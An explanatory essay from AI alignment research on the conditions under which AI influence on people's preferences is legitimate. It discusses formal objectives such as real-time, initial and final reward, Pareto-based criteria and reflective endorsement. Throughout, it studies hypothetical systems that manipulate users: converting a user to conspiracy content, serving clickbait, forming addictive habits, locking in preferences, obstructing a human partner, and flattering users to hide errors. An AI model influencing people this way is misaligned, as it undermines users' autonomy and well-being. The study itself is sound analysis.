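# Conditions for legitimate AI influence on human preferences

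## What preference influence is and why a condition is needed

Recommender systems, chatbots and AI assistants give people what they want, but over time they can also change what people want. Some of these changes are welcome, as when a tutoring program leads a pupil to like algebra. Others may give people reason to object, as when a video feed draws a user into conspiracy theories. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people wish, have proposed several conditions for distinguishing permissible from impermissible influence on preferences, but they disagree about which condition is right.

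Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce the problem with a user named Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard what she said and help her order fast food. If the assistant follows the first request, it overrules an adult about what she eats, but following the second defeats the purpose of the first, which Alice made for exactly this situation.

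The problem gets worse if the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant soothes her and goes along with her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up genuinely content, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request. The assistant is no longer just choosing between her earlier and later preferences, because it has helped to produce the later ones.

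### Preferences, beliefs and the baseline

A preference is whatever leads a person to rank one option or outcome above another, from a passing want to a lasting value. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with a person's identity, and abstract values. These layers coexist and can conflict. Alice may have both a craving and a resolution to eat well on the same evening. If so, her second request doesn't show that she has changed, because the craving may only be stronger at that moment. To an observer, a temporary shift like this looks much like a change in her preferences.

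*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preferences, which concern what the world ought to be like, from beliefs, which concern what it is like. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Alice wants to avoid burgers partly because of what she thinks they do to her. An assistant that calms her down may have changed only her estimate of the danger and not her tastes, but she orders the same meal whichever of the two changed.

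People also have preferences about their own preferences. Alice may wish that she did not want fast food. Franklin and colleagues call this a meta-preference, and give the example of people who have racist or sexist instincts and would rather not have them. Alice's meta-preference is not enough to show that her first request should bind, because Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held ordinary preference, and we don't know how strong Alice's is. They also describe preference-change preferences, which concern how a preference changes. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for vegetables through cooking lessons but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages.

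Alice might have drifted back to fast food on her own, so without a baseline for comparison we can't say that an assistant changed her. The baseline is what would have happened with no system, with a fixed text to read, or with a human adviser. Preference influence is the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the AI system and how they would have developed under the baseline. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for a teaching system may be a human tutor, who also changes pupils.

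### A model in which the person can change

Most work on training AI systems to take a sequence of actions starts from the Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. A fixed reward function scores each transition, and the best policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) is the one with the highest expected total score.

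The word "fixed" is what causes trouble for Alice. Carroll and colleagues therefore extend the model to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$ of the outside world;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, where each $\theta$ stands for one condition that the person's mind may be in;
- a set of actions $A$ open to the AI system;
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probabilities of the next state and of the next $\theta$ together, so that an action can move the person as well as the world;
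- one reward function $R_\theta$ for each $\theta$.

The last two parts are new. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, so the same event can receive two scores, one from Alice as she was and one from Alice as she is. A person in one condition can also score what happens to her in another. For example, when Alice is resolute, she has a view about what the assistant should do when she is weak, which is why she left instructions.

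What goes into $\theta$ is deliberately broad. In the paper it covers anything that affects the person's evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reason is practical: $R_\theta$ is whatever the best available learning technique would produce if one used it to find out how the person currently rates each possible event, and current techniques do not separate a considered value from a bad mood. (Kanwal and Tran give beliefs a variable of their own, which a condition about beliefs requires.)

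With this in place, influence has an exact definition. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of conditions that the person passes through over $H$ steps. Under a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing, these sequences have some probability distribution, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

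$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person in this sense. If one optimal policy does not change the distribution, the objective creates no such incentive.

Both definitions are broader than ordinary usage, and neither mentions intention. The paper's example is an objective that rewards a system only for acting at random. The system's success doesn't depend on the user's mind, but if random behaviour happens to change the user, the objective still carries an influence incentive. The definitions also don't distinguish good influence from bad, so an effective maths tutor counts as readily as a propagandist. They also assume that the system has some way of doing nothing, which is often doubtful, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. In an example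 about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice and concede that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's main example is simpler than the one about Alice. Bob uses an AI system that can, at each step, either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then does nothing, he goes back to his natural condition. Only Bob's mind changes in this example, while the outside world stays the same.

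Showing the content is worth −100 to Bob as he is now and +100 to Bob once he has changed. An appendix to the paper describes a mathematically identical case, about an AI personal trainer and a tired user, which also gives the payoffs for doing nothing.

| Action | Bob as he is | Bob once changed |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Each column scores an action the same way whatever condition Bob is in when it happens. Bob currently wants the system never to show him this material, even if he somehow becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he does become one, he will want the system always to show it, even if he later reverts. Over ten steps, doing nothing every time scores 100 in the first column and −1,000 in the second, while showing the content every time scores −1,000 in the first and +1,000 in the second. Any mixture of the two actions scores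 below the maximum in both columns.

No single policy is best for both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. If one policy is optimal under all of them, the choice is easy. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which self's scores count. Most readers will choose Bob as he is now, but they are drawing on what they know about conspiracy theories, which the table doesn't include. In the personal trainer's case, which has the same numbers, many people's sympathies shift towards the changed self.

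The ambiguity depends little on the particular numbers, since it only requires that Bob rank the two actions differently in his two conditions. The sizes of the numbers matter when we add scores across the two columns. Suppose the objective is to maximise the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, in whatever condition he is in at the time. Over two steps, leaving him alone is better (20 against 0). Over three, showing the content scores −100 once and 100 twice, for a total of 100, against 30 for doing nothing. This objective therefore creates an influence incentive when there are three or more steps. If Bob's initial preferences determined the score at every step instead, the best policy would be to do nothing, and there would be no influence incentive.

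A critic might say that −100 understates Bob's objection. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the time he would spend as one, and then the total would never favour changing him. The paper replies that the changed Bob could raise his own figure in the same way, and the natural Bob could raise his again, without end. Adding the two Bobs' scores also assumes that a point is worth the same to each, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense even between two moments of one life. The reply seems sound, but it shows only that the comparison cannot be made from the two Bobs' scores, not that it is impossible.

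The choice would also remain, though it would be harder to see, if we counted Bob's condition as part of the state of the world and wrote a single reward function that takes it into account. This would turn the DR-MDP back into an ordinary Markov decision process, but at the step where Bob changes, the function would still have to score the change by his old standards or his new ones. Using his standards at the start of each step gives the objective that favoured converting him after three steps.

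### Objectives and constraints

For many systems, designers cannot avoid such a choice by forbidding influence altogether. Any content a social media feed selects will affect the people who read it, and a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant is meant to influence its users, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Kanwal and Tran go further and regard influence on preferences as natural and expected, which makes neutrality the wrong goal. If some influence is unavoidable and some of it is good, a designer needs a condition that separates legitimate influence from the rest, and this condition can enter the design in two ways.

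An objective is what the system maximises. In the DR-MDP it assigns a number $U(\xi)$ to each whole course of events $\xi$, including the changes in the person, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected number. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and criteria of this general kind and find fault with all of them, some for rewarding undesirable influence and others for extreme caution. A constraint is what the system may not do, however well it would score by doing it. Kanwal and Tran build their proposal this way: the system tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only by policies that respect certain limits on how it changes the person. (They call the limits meta-preferences, a looser use of the word than that of Franklin and colleagues.)

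In practice, gains elsewhere can offset a low score but not a violated constraint. Under scores alone, two later scores of +100 outweigh Bob's −100. One of the eight proposals keeps the same scores but also requires the distribution of Bob's conditions to stay exactly as it would be under inaction. This rules out the policy that would earn the later scores, so the system does nothing. It would also do nothing for a user whom a little influence would greatly help, which is the usual complaint against strict constraints.

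The same idea can serve as an objective or a constraint, with different results. One example is the idea that a person should approve, in retrospect, of how a system has changed them. As an objective, it rewards the system for producing as much approval as it can, by whatever means. As a constraint, in Kanwal and Tran's version, it limits how dissatisfied the person may be in retrospect, and the system gains nothing by raising approval beyond what the limit requires. The system could still meet the constraint by influencing the person to approve, but it has less reason to. A proposal that "the user must endorse the change" is therefore incomplete until its author says whether endorsement is an objective or a constraint.

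### What one would have to examine

The candidate conditions also differ in the evidence that they call for, and Alice's soothing assistant shows how.

Some conditions depend on the person's own verdict. Applying them means asking Alice, and the difficulty is deciding which version of her to ask: the one who gave the first instruction, the contented one at the end, or perhaps one who has had time to think and knows the medical facts. Deference to existing preferences and reflective endorsement are both conditions of this kind, and they differ mainly in which version's verdict counts.

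Applying an influence bound instead means estimating how far or how quickly Alice's preferences have moved from where they would have been under the baseline, and comparing the estimate with a limit. The result does not depend on her opinion of the change or on its direction. An assistant that had moved her just as far towards vegetables would get the same result.

To apply a condition about beliefs, the examiner looks at what Alice now thinks is true. The influence fails if the assistant falsely told her that her blood pressure was nothing to worry about, however happy she is and however little her preferences shifted. It passes if the assistant told her only true things and she relaxed as a result.

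Other conditions concern how the change came about, including whether Alice agreed to it, whether she knew it was happening, and whether it worked through her capacity to reflect or bypassed it. A preference-change preference is a standard of this type, and the DR-MDP is poorly suited to expressing one. Its reward functions score actions and states of the world, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these functions cannot directly score the change from one $\theta$ to another. Alice can register in the model that she dislikes being soothed, but she has no direct way to register that she would accept the same change of heart if it came from a frank talk with her doctor.

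Two of Kanwal and Tran's five constraints don't fit well under any of these headings. Inner coherence concerns whether a person's layers of preference support one another or conflict, and an assistant could improve Alice's coherence by either strengthening her resolve or dissolving it. Empowerment concerns the options that remain open to her. The less certain a system is about what a person wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future. An assistant unsure which of Alice's conflicting preferences reflects what she wants would then have some reason to keep fast food available, even though that is the one option she asked it to remove.

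## Deferring to the preferences a person has, had or could have

A designer can avoid ruling on the merits of conspiracy theories by letting Bob's own preferences settle what the system may do. But Bob's preferences change, so the designer still has to choose which ones to consult. The system could follow the preferences he has at each moment, the ones he had when it started, or every set that he could come to have. Carroll and colleagues write each option as a formula, and each has a different problem.

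### Present preferences

Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences that the person holds at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

The subscript on $\theta$ changes because only the preferences a person has at step $t$ determine the score for that step. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement (trial and error, with a reward for good results) already maximise something close to this. Their developers usually use engagement, such as clicks, as the reward, and people click according to their tastes and moods at the time.

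This is the objective that favoured converting Bob from the third step. His objection lowers the system's score only once, by 110 points compared with leaving him alone, while his later approval raises it by 90 at every step. It takes two of these gains to outweigh the loss, and the advantage keeps growing after that.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result (Theorem 1) for a finite setting without chance, in which a person can be in either of two conditions. The person starts in the first, enters the second only if the system takes a particular action, and can never go back. Suppose that some policy, once the person has changed, earns a higher average score per step in the long run than any policy that leaves the person as they were. Then, if the horizon (the number of steps over which the system maximises) is long enough, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward changes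 the person. The proof works like the arithmetic for Bob, in that bringing about the change takes a limited number of steps and lowers the total score by a limited amount, while the difference between the averages keeps accumulating. The theorem does not cover Bob himself, because he reverts when the system stops showing him the content, but stopping would not raise the system's score.

The theorem sets no limit on how much the original person may mind. Any finite objection loses to a long enough future.

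Real-time reward can even override a preference that both selves share. In another of the paper's examples, a person in one condition gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. In the other condition, the figures are 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, however, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them at every step except the last earns 185, because the second self gives everything a higher score. Carroll and colleagues think the system still should not move the person to the higher-scoring condition, since the two selves agree and the person's autonomy should prevail. This seems right, because the extra 20 points might mean only that the second self scores more generously.

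### How far ahead the system plans

If changing Bob pays only from the third step, an obvious remedy is to plan over fewer steps. Myopic reward takes this to the limit. At each step the system picks whatever the person would score highest at that moment, and it ignores all consequences. Such a system leaves the original Bob alone. (If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, it would go on showing him the content, because at that moment he wants it.)

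A shorter horizon also prevents some kinds of influence. If a plan to persuade someone takes twenty steps, a system trained on ten-step episodes can never complete it, and so never learns that it works. The same limit applies to teaching someone a difficult concept.

In the paper's clickbait example, a reader starts out trusting a site's recommendations. Clickbait earns a higher score than ordinary news at the moment of the click, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations and giving lower scores from then on. A system with a horizon of one step serves clickbait because it doesn't count those later scores. A system that looks two or more steps ahead, and replans at every step, serves news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

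So shortening the horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob and creates the incentive to mislead the reader. Changing the horizon can also either create or remove the incentive for a single kind of influence. In one example from the paper's appendix, a system must commit either to doing nothing or to influence. Doing nothing scores 1 at every step. Influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off.

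| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

Influence is optimal at horizons from 6 to 15 steps and no others. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case, which they admit is contrived, where influence is optimal at every odd horizon but no even one.

A designer who knew these figures could choose a safe horizon, but a real service can influence its users in many ways, each with its own range. The paper describes a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait. The longer horizon lets the system learn to form addictive habits, which takes many steps. The paper acknowledges that whether recommenders now in use find such strategies is an open empirical question.

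It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in the whole session. Although the system looks myopic because it picks only the next video, its prediction depends on what the user and the system do afterwards. When developers retrain the predictor on data from the latest version and deploy it again, each round can make the choices slightly better at lengthening sessions. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate predictions and a stable environment, repeated rounds lead to the same policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. The effective horizon is then the whole session rather than one video. Real services satisfy these assumptions only roughly, so the argument shows a tendency towards that policy but not how strong the tendency is.

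### Starting preferences

Another approach is to score every step by the preferences that the person had at the beginning. This is initial reward:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

Since the sum doesn't include later preferences, the system appears to have no incentive to change them. One common way of training AI systems can be read as using this objective. Developers learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train the system to maximise it, so the system is optimised for the preferences those people had when they gave the feedback, even if those preferences later change.

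Initial reward works well for Bob if the system starts when he is in his natural condition, because the best policy is then to do nothing. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when it starts, the best policy is to keep showing him the content. Should he happen to recover his old views, he will want it to stop, but only his initial preferences count, so the optimal policy is to convert him again. This is preference lock-in, in which the system holds a person to preferences that they would otherwise have outgrown. A therapy chatbot could do the same to a user who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them.

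Carroll and colleagues also imagine how lock-in could occur in *Overcooked*, a cooperative video game in which a human and an AI run a kitchen. Every soup takes three onions, and someone must then fetch a plate and deliver it. The human cares about the score and enjoys delivering plates but not handling onions. Tasks become more enjoyable with practice. Under initial reward, the AI has an incentive to stop the human from ever using an onion, even when carrying one across the kitchen would raise the score, because a human who came to like onions would deliver fewer plates. Under real-time reward, the AI has an incentive to block the plates until the human gives up and starts on the onions, because each soup offers three chances to enjoy an onion and only one to enjoy a plate. In both cases the AI manipulates the human by getting in the way, and the only difference is whether it judges enjoyment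 by the human's initial preferences or by their preferences at the time.

Retraining the system from time to time on fresh feedback may not cure lock-in, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more of the same when asked again.

Initial reward can also fail in the opposite direction. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant's best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. This removes the desire that the policy was meant to satisfy, and the assistant keeps encouraging him while he rates his life at −10 per step. However low that rating was, the best policy would be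 the same, because the objective doesn't depend on it.

A second example has the same structure. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one unit short of his target. The assistant makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but now scores his situation at −5.

Derek's example refutes the argument for initial reward as a safeguard against influence, because a system can ignore a person's future preferences and still have an incentive to change them. This holds even if the assistant did right by Derek. One could argue that it did, since he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and his unhappiness therefore doesn't show that the assistant betrayed him. Carroll and colleagues reply that it seems undesirable to keep someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal they have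 abandoned, though they grant that momentary scores are an imperfect standard.

### Lock-in across a population

An assistant that keeps updating its picture of the user, instead of holding to the first one, should cause less lock-in. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine this case with a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Their simulations contain 1,000 pairs of a user and an assistant. A user's values are a point $V$ in a space of 60 dimensions, and the assistant's estimate of them is another point, $M$. A third point, $E$, stands for the values that best fit current social conditions, and it moves as conditions change. Leaving out the pull of other people and random variation, each pair follows two equations:

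$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M).$$

The user learns from experience and moves towards $E$ at rate $w$. The assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$. The estimate lags behind the user because it averages over the past, and the assistant pulls the user back towards it with strength $\alpha$. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant influences the user.

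If conditions change at a constant speed, the user ends up trailing them by the distance that $E$ covers in $(1/w)(1 + \alpha/\lambda)$ steps. With the default learning rate of 0.05 and no assistant, the user is 20 steps behind. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at their default of 0.1, the lag doubles to 40 steps, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 increases it to 120. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, every increase in $\alpha$ makes the combined error of user and assistant larger, so any fixed strength above zero adds to that error.

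The distance between the user and the assistant's estimate, on the other hand, does not depend on $\alpha$. It is always the distance $E$ moves in $1/\lambda$ steps (ten by default). In the model, people use their assistant less when its estimate of them is wrong. A more influential assistant therefore keeps them further behind the times without giving them any more reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and add that a flattering assistant could hide even this discrepancy.

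They also simulated sudden changes in conditions. After an extreme change, a population with $\alpha$ at 0.1 recovered quickly. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, people stayed badly adapted for the rest of the 150-step run and continued to rely heavily on their assistants. Recovery times rose most steeply where influence was strong ($\alpha$ above 0.25) and updating was slow ($\lambda$ below 0.1). This kind of lock-in is milder than Bob's, because Bob's system would convert him again each time he recovered. If conditions stay constant after the shock, the assistant's estimate eventually catches up and the user in the two equations reaches the new values, though much later.

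The effect becomes larger when social conditions depend on what people value. Suppose that institutions adjust towards the population's average values at rate $\kappa$, while outside forces such as new technology push conditions along at speed $v$. The whole society then moves at

$$\frac{v}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

If institutions respond as fast as individuals learn ($\kappa = w$), a society without assistants moves at $v/2$. It moves at $v/3$ with the default assistants and at $v/7$ when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The assistants slow changes in people, which in turn slows changes in the institutions that people would otherwise have had to adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. In networks where a few people have very many connections, lock-in among those few spreads disproportionately to everyone else.

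These results show how a mechanism could work, but they don't measure what assistants do to people, since the model uses no human data. Its main conclusion also follows almost directly from its assumptions. The assistant can only pull users towards their past, and any distance from current conditions counts as a loss, so keeping one's values while society changes can never have value in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary and say that they make no ethical prescription. The model adds to the examples of Bob and Derek by showing that a persuasive assistant with an outdated picture of its user is enough to cause lock-in, even without an objective that privileges the past.

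The proposed remedy is to let $\alpha$ fall when the user is far from $E$ and rise again once the user has adapted. The assistant should also update its estimate faster during the change. Otherwise the estimate still reflects the user's old preferences and pulls them back as soon as $\alpha$ rises. This works in the simulation, where $E$ is known. A real assistant would have to judge which values suit current conditions and how far its user is from them, so it would no longer be deferring to the user.

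### Every preference the person could have

Instead of picking one self, a designer could require all of them to agree. Carroll and colleagues call their version of this idea ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a policy $\pi$ can expect when the self in condition $\theta$ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

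Every self the person could become under some policy must rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. ParetoUD then requires that a policy be Pareto efficient among those that pass. This excludes a policy if another that passes is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

The criterion has two advantages. Unlike a ban on influence, it permits influence that every self welcomes. It also never adds one self's scores to another's, so a self that gives high scores gets no extra weight. Each of the other seven objectives in the paper can, in some setting, produce a policy that at least one self considers worse than having no system.

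Suppose the system shows Bob the conspiracy content $k$ times in $H$ steps. By his current standards, the total is $10H - 110k$, against $10H$ for doing nothing, so even one showing fails the test. The changed Bob would rate the same policy at $200k - 100H$ and welcome every showing, but any one self can veto a policy, which leaves only inaction. The same is true for the tired user of the personal trainer, whose numbers are identical, and for Derek, whose later self would hate being a poet.

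The paper does give a case in which the criterion permits influence. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can persuade Taylor to choose either career or do nothing. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so no policy is best for every possible self. But every self ranks remaining stuck last, so the criterion permits either kind of persuasion and rules out inaction. ParetoUD doesn't determine which career the AI should encourage, and the paper suggests that voting rules might help. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Tomašev and colleagues discuss, proposes a weighted combination of the values of past, present and future selves. That would settle Taylor's case, but it requires the comparisons between selves that unanimity was meant to avoid.

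Giving a veto to every self that the system could produce has the odd consequence that selves who never exist can rule out good influence. Suppose that a tutoring system could teach a pupil algebra but could also, by humiliating the pupil, produce someone who hates all lessons. That person's low scores for lessons count against the good teaching too, even if the system would never humiliate anyone. A less capable system that could not produce such a pupil might pass while giving the same lessons. The more ways a system has of changing people, the harder it becomes for anything it does to pass.

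Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD is trivial. They argue that inaction always satisfies it, so in realistic settings ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and that it can't do better without a further account of how to evaluate changes in preferences. The claim about inaction is slightly too strong. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, because it is as good as itself, but it isn't always Pareto efficient, and it isn't in Taylor's case. The complaint that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing is harder to answer. Taylor's selves happen to agree about the worst outcome, but where a change of mind reverses a person's view of what the system does, as with Bob, some self will nearly always object.

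In 2024, Carroll and colleagues had already called the criterion's conservatism its main weakness, but they suggested that if no action is unambiguously good, this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. That is sensible for a feed that turns people into conspiracy theorists, but the same reasoning applies to the personal trainer, although many of its users might later be glad of the push. To permit the trainer and forbid the feed, a designer needs some reason beyond the various selves' scores to trust the energetic user's judgement more than the conspiracy theorist's.

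## Reflective endorsement

Reflective endorsement is the condition that a person approves of a change when they consider it afterwards or under better conditions for judging. A designer could use this condition to distinguish the energetic user from the conspiracy theorist, who both approve of what the system did to them. Defenders of the condition disagree about whose approval is needed. Some require approval from the person as they are after the change, others look to the person's higher-order desires, and others require approval from an idealised version of the person who knows more and thinks more clearly.

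### Approval by the later self

Kanwal and Tran ask the person as they are at the end. They point out that people often regret what pleased them at the time and are later glad of efforts that felt costly. Let $\tau$ be the whole course of events over $T$ steps, including the changes in the person, and let $\theta_T$ be the person's final preferences. The quantity $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$ measures how dissatisfied the person is with $\tau$, judged from $\theta_T$. It is high if they would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. A policy is admissible only if

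$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the dissatisfaction that the designer is willing to tolerate. This constraint would have protected Derek. Once he was a poet he hated it, so he would have preferred a course of events in which the assistant left him alone.

Kanwal and Tran leave several choices open, and each can change the verdict. The designer has to decide how to elicit the dissatisfaction, which parts of the past count as revisable, and which layer of preference to consult if the person's wants and values still disagree at $T$. The verdict can also depend on the date, since a gruelling course may fail the test on its last day and pass it a year later. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring approval over a period, or adding up regrets with a discount, but they use a single date for simplicity.

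### Approval by higher-order desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an account of the will in which approval of a desire comes from the person who has it, at the time of acting. People's higher-order desires, or meta-preferences, include desires about which desire should move them to act. One addict craves a drug but does not want the craving to move him to act. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he does not identify with. Another has the same craving and is glad to act on it.

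Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, discuss such accounts in connection with recommender systems. They call these accounts internalist because, on them, a person's autonomy depends on whether their motives fit with the rest of their psychology, not on whether the motives look reasonable to anyone else. They object that even an addict may then count as autonomous if he wills to be guided by his craving. (They call him the unwilling addict, but their description fits Frankfurt's willing one.) Other internalists look to a person's value judgements or long-term plans instead of higher-order desires.

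AI influence meets this condition if the new preference fits the person's higher-order desires. For example, if Alice wishes she did not want fast food, and that wish stays the same, an assistant that weakens her craving meets the condition and one that strengthens it does not.

Kanwal and Tran's inner coherence constraint is a formal relative of this idea. One of their four layers, the one for commitments bound up with identity, draws on Frankfurt's work. Let $D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t)$ measure how far the layers disagree at step $t$, where $s_t$ is the person's situation, including what they believe about it. The constraint limits the total disagreement over time:

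$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a smaller value gives less weight to conflict in the distant future. The measure of disagreement depends on how the designer represents the layers. If only rankings are reliable, the designer can count the pairs of options that two layers put in opposite orders. If each layer gives a probability for each action, the designer can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which (in bits) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose Alice would choose a burger over a salad 90% of the time if she followed her cravings, but the salad 90% of the time if she followed her values. The divergence between these two layers is about 0.53. Either curing the craving or talking her out of her values would reduce it to 0.

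Kanwal and Tran favor the higher layer. In their example, a person works longer and longer hours to support a family until the hours undermine family life, and they suggest revising the working goal so that it serves the commitment again. The formula does not include this preference, so a designer who wants it has to add it.

### Approval by an idealised self

A designer can ask what a hypothetical, better-placed judge would say. In the 1950s, the philosophers Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt evaluated things by the reactions of an ideal observer. Firth's observer is omniscient, while Brandt's is well informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise a normal person. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a system aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Carroll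 and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to an individual.

In the DR-MDP, this becomes privileged reward. The designer picks one condition $\theta^*$ as the right standard and scores every step by it:

$$U_{\text{PR}} = R_{\theta^*}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \dots + R_{\theta^*}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

The person never has to be in condition $\theta^*$, or even be able to reach it. The system leaves Bob alone if the designer privileges his natural condition, and the trainer nudges its user if the designer privileges the user's energetic condition. Many people would want both results, but the two cases have the same numbers, so the designer cannot find the right $\theta^*$ by inspecting the model. Derek's case shows that privileging a condition does not guarantee that the person stays in it.

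Someone also has to find out what the idealised self wants. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to do this and doubt that either is practical. The system could start from ordinary feedback and correct for human error, but this requires an accurate model of the errors. Without one, it may infer from a weak chess player's losses that the player wanted to lose. Earlier work they cite shows that, in general, a system cannot learn both a person's biases and their goals from behaviour alone. The other way is to put people in conditions so good that their feedback needs no correction, but this would require making them omniscient, which is impossible.

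### Influence that produces its own approval

A system that can change people may also be able to change whether they approve. If so, approval cannot show that the influence was legitimate, because the influence produced it. This is the self-validation objection, and it is most serious when approval is the objective. Carroll and colleagues call that objective final reward. The person's last condition, $\theta_H$, scores every step:

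$$U_{\text{FR}} = R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

The argument for relying on a person's last judgement is that people's judgements generally improve with time, so the last one should be the best. But under this standard, the best policy can be to change the person, even when a system takes only one action. If the system does nothing, Bob stays as he is and scores the outcome +10. If it shows him conspiracy content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the outcome +100, so the best policy is to show him the content.

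Real-time reward favours converting Bob only from the third step, because it counts his original −100 once. Final reward never counts the −100, so the result would be the same if it were −1,000,000.

Kanwal and Tran's constraint is safer than this objective, but it does not protect Bob. Suppose we use his final standards to measure his dissatisfaction as the best total available minus the total he got. If the system shows him the content at all ten steps, he ends as a conspiracy theorist and scores the whole course at 1,000, the best total available. His dissatisfaction is zero, the same as if the system had left him alone.

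The constraint can also penalize the system for letting Bob recover. If the system shows him the content nine times and then stops, he is back to normal at the end. He rates the course −890, whereas he would have rated doing nothing throughout 100, so his dissatisfaction is 990. After the ninth showing, the system could meet a strict tolerance only by showing him the content once more.

Higher-order desires can also be manipulated. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann is devoted to philosophy and has worked hard at it for years. Beth is as talented but has other interests, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with a copy of Ann's. Beth now endorses her new devotion as fully as Ann endorses hers. According to Bonicalzi and colleagues, internalists usually accept the unwelcome conclusion in such cases. Here, that means accepting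 that Beth is as autonomous as Ann.

An idealised self is harder to manipulate because the system cannot turn the person into it. But the system has to estimate what that self wants. If it learns from people it has already influenced, that influence may also change its estimate.

### Ratings and sycophancy

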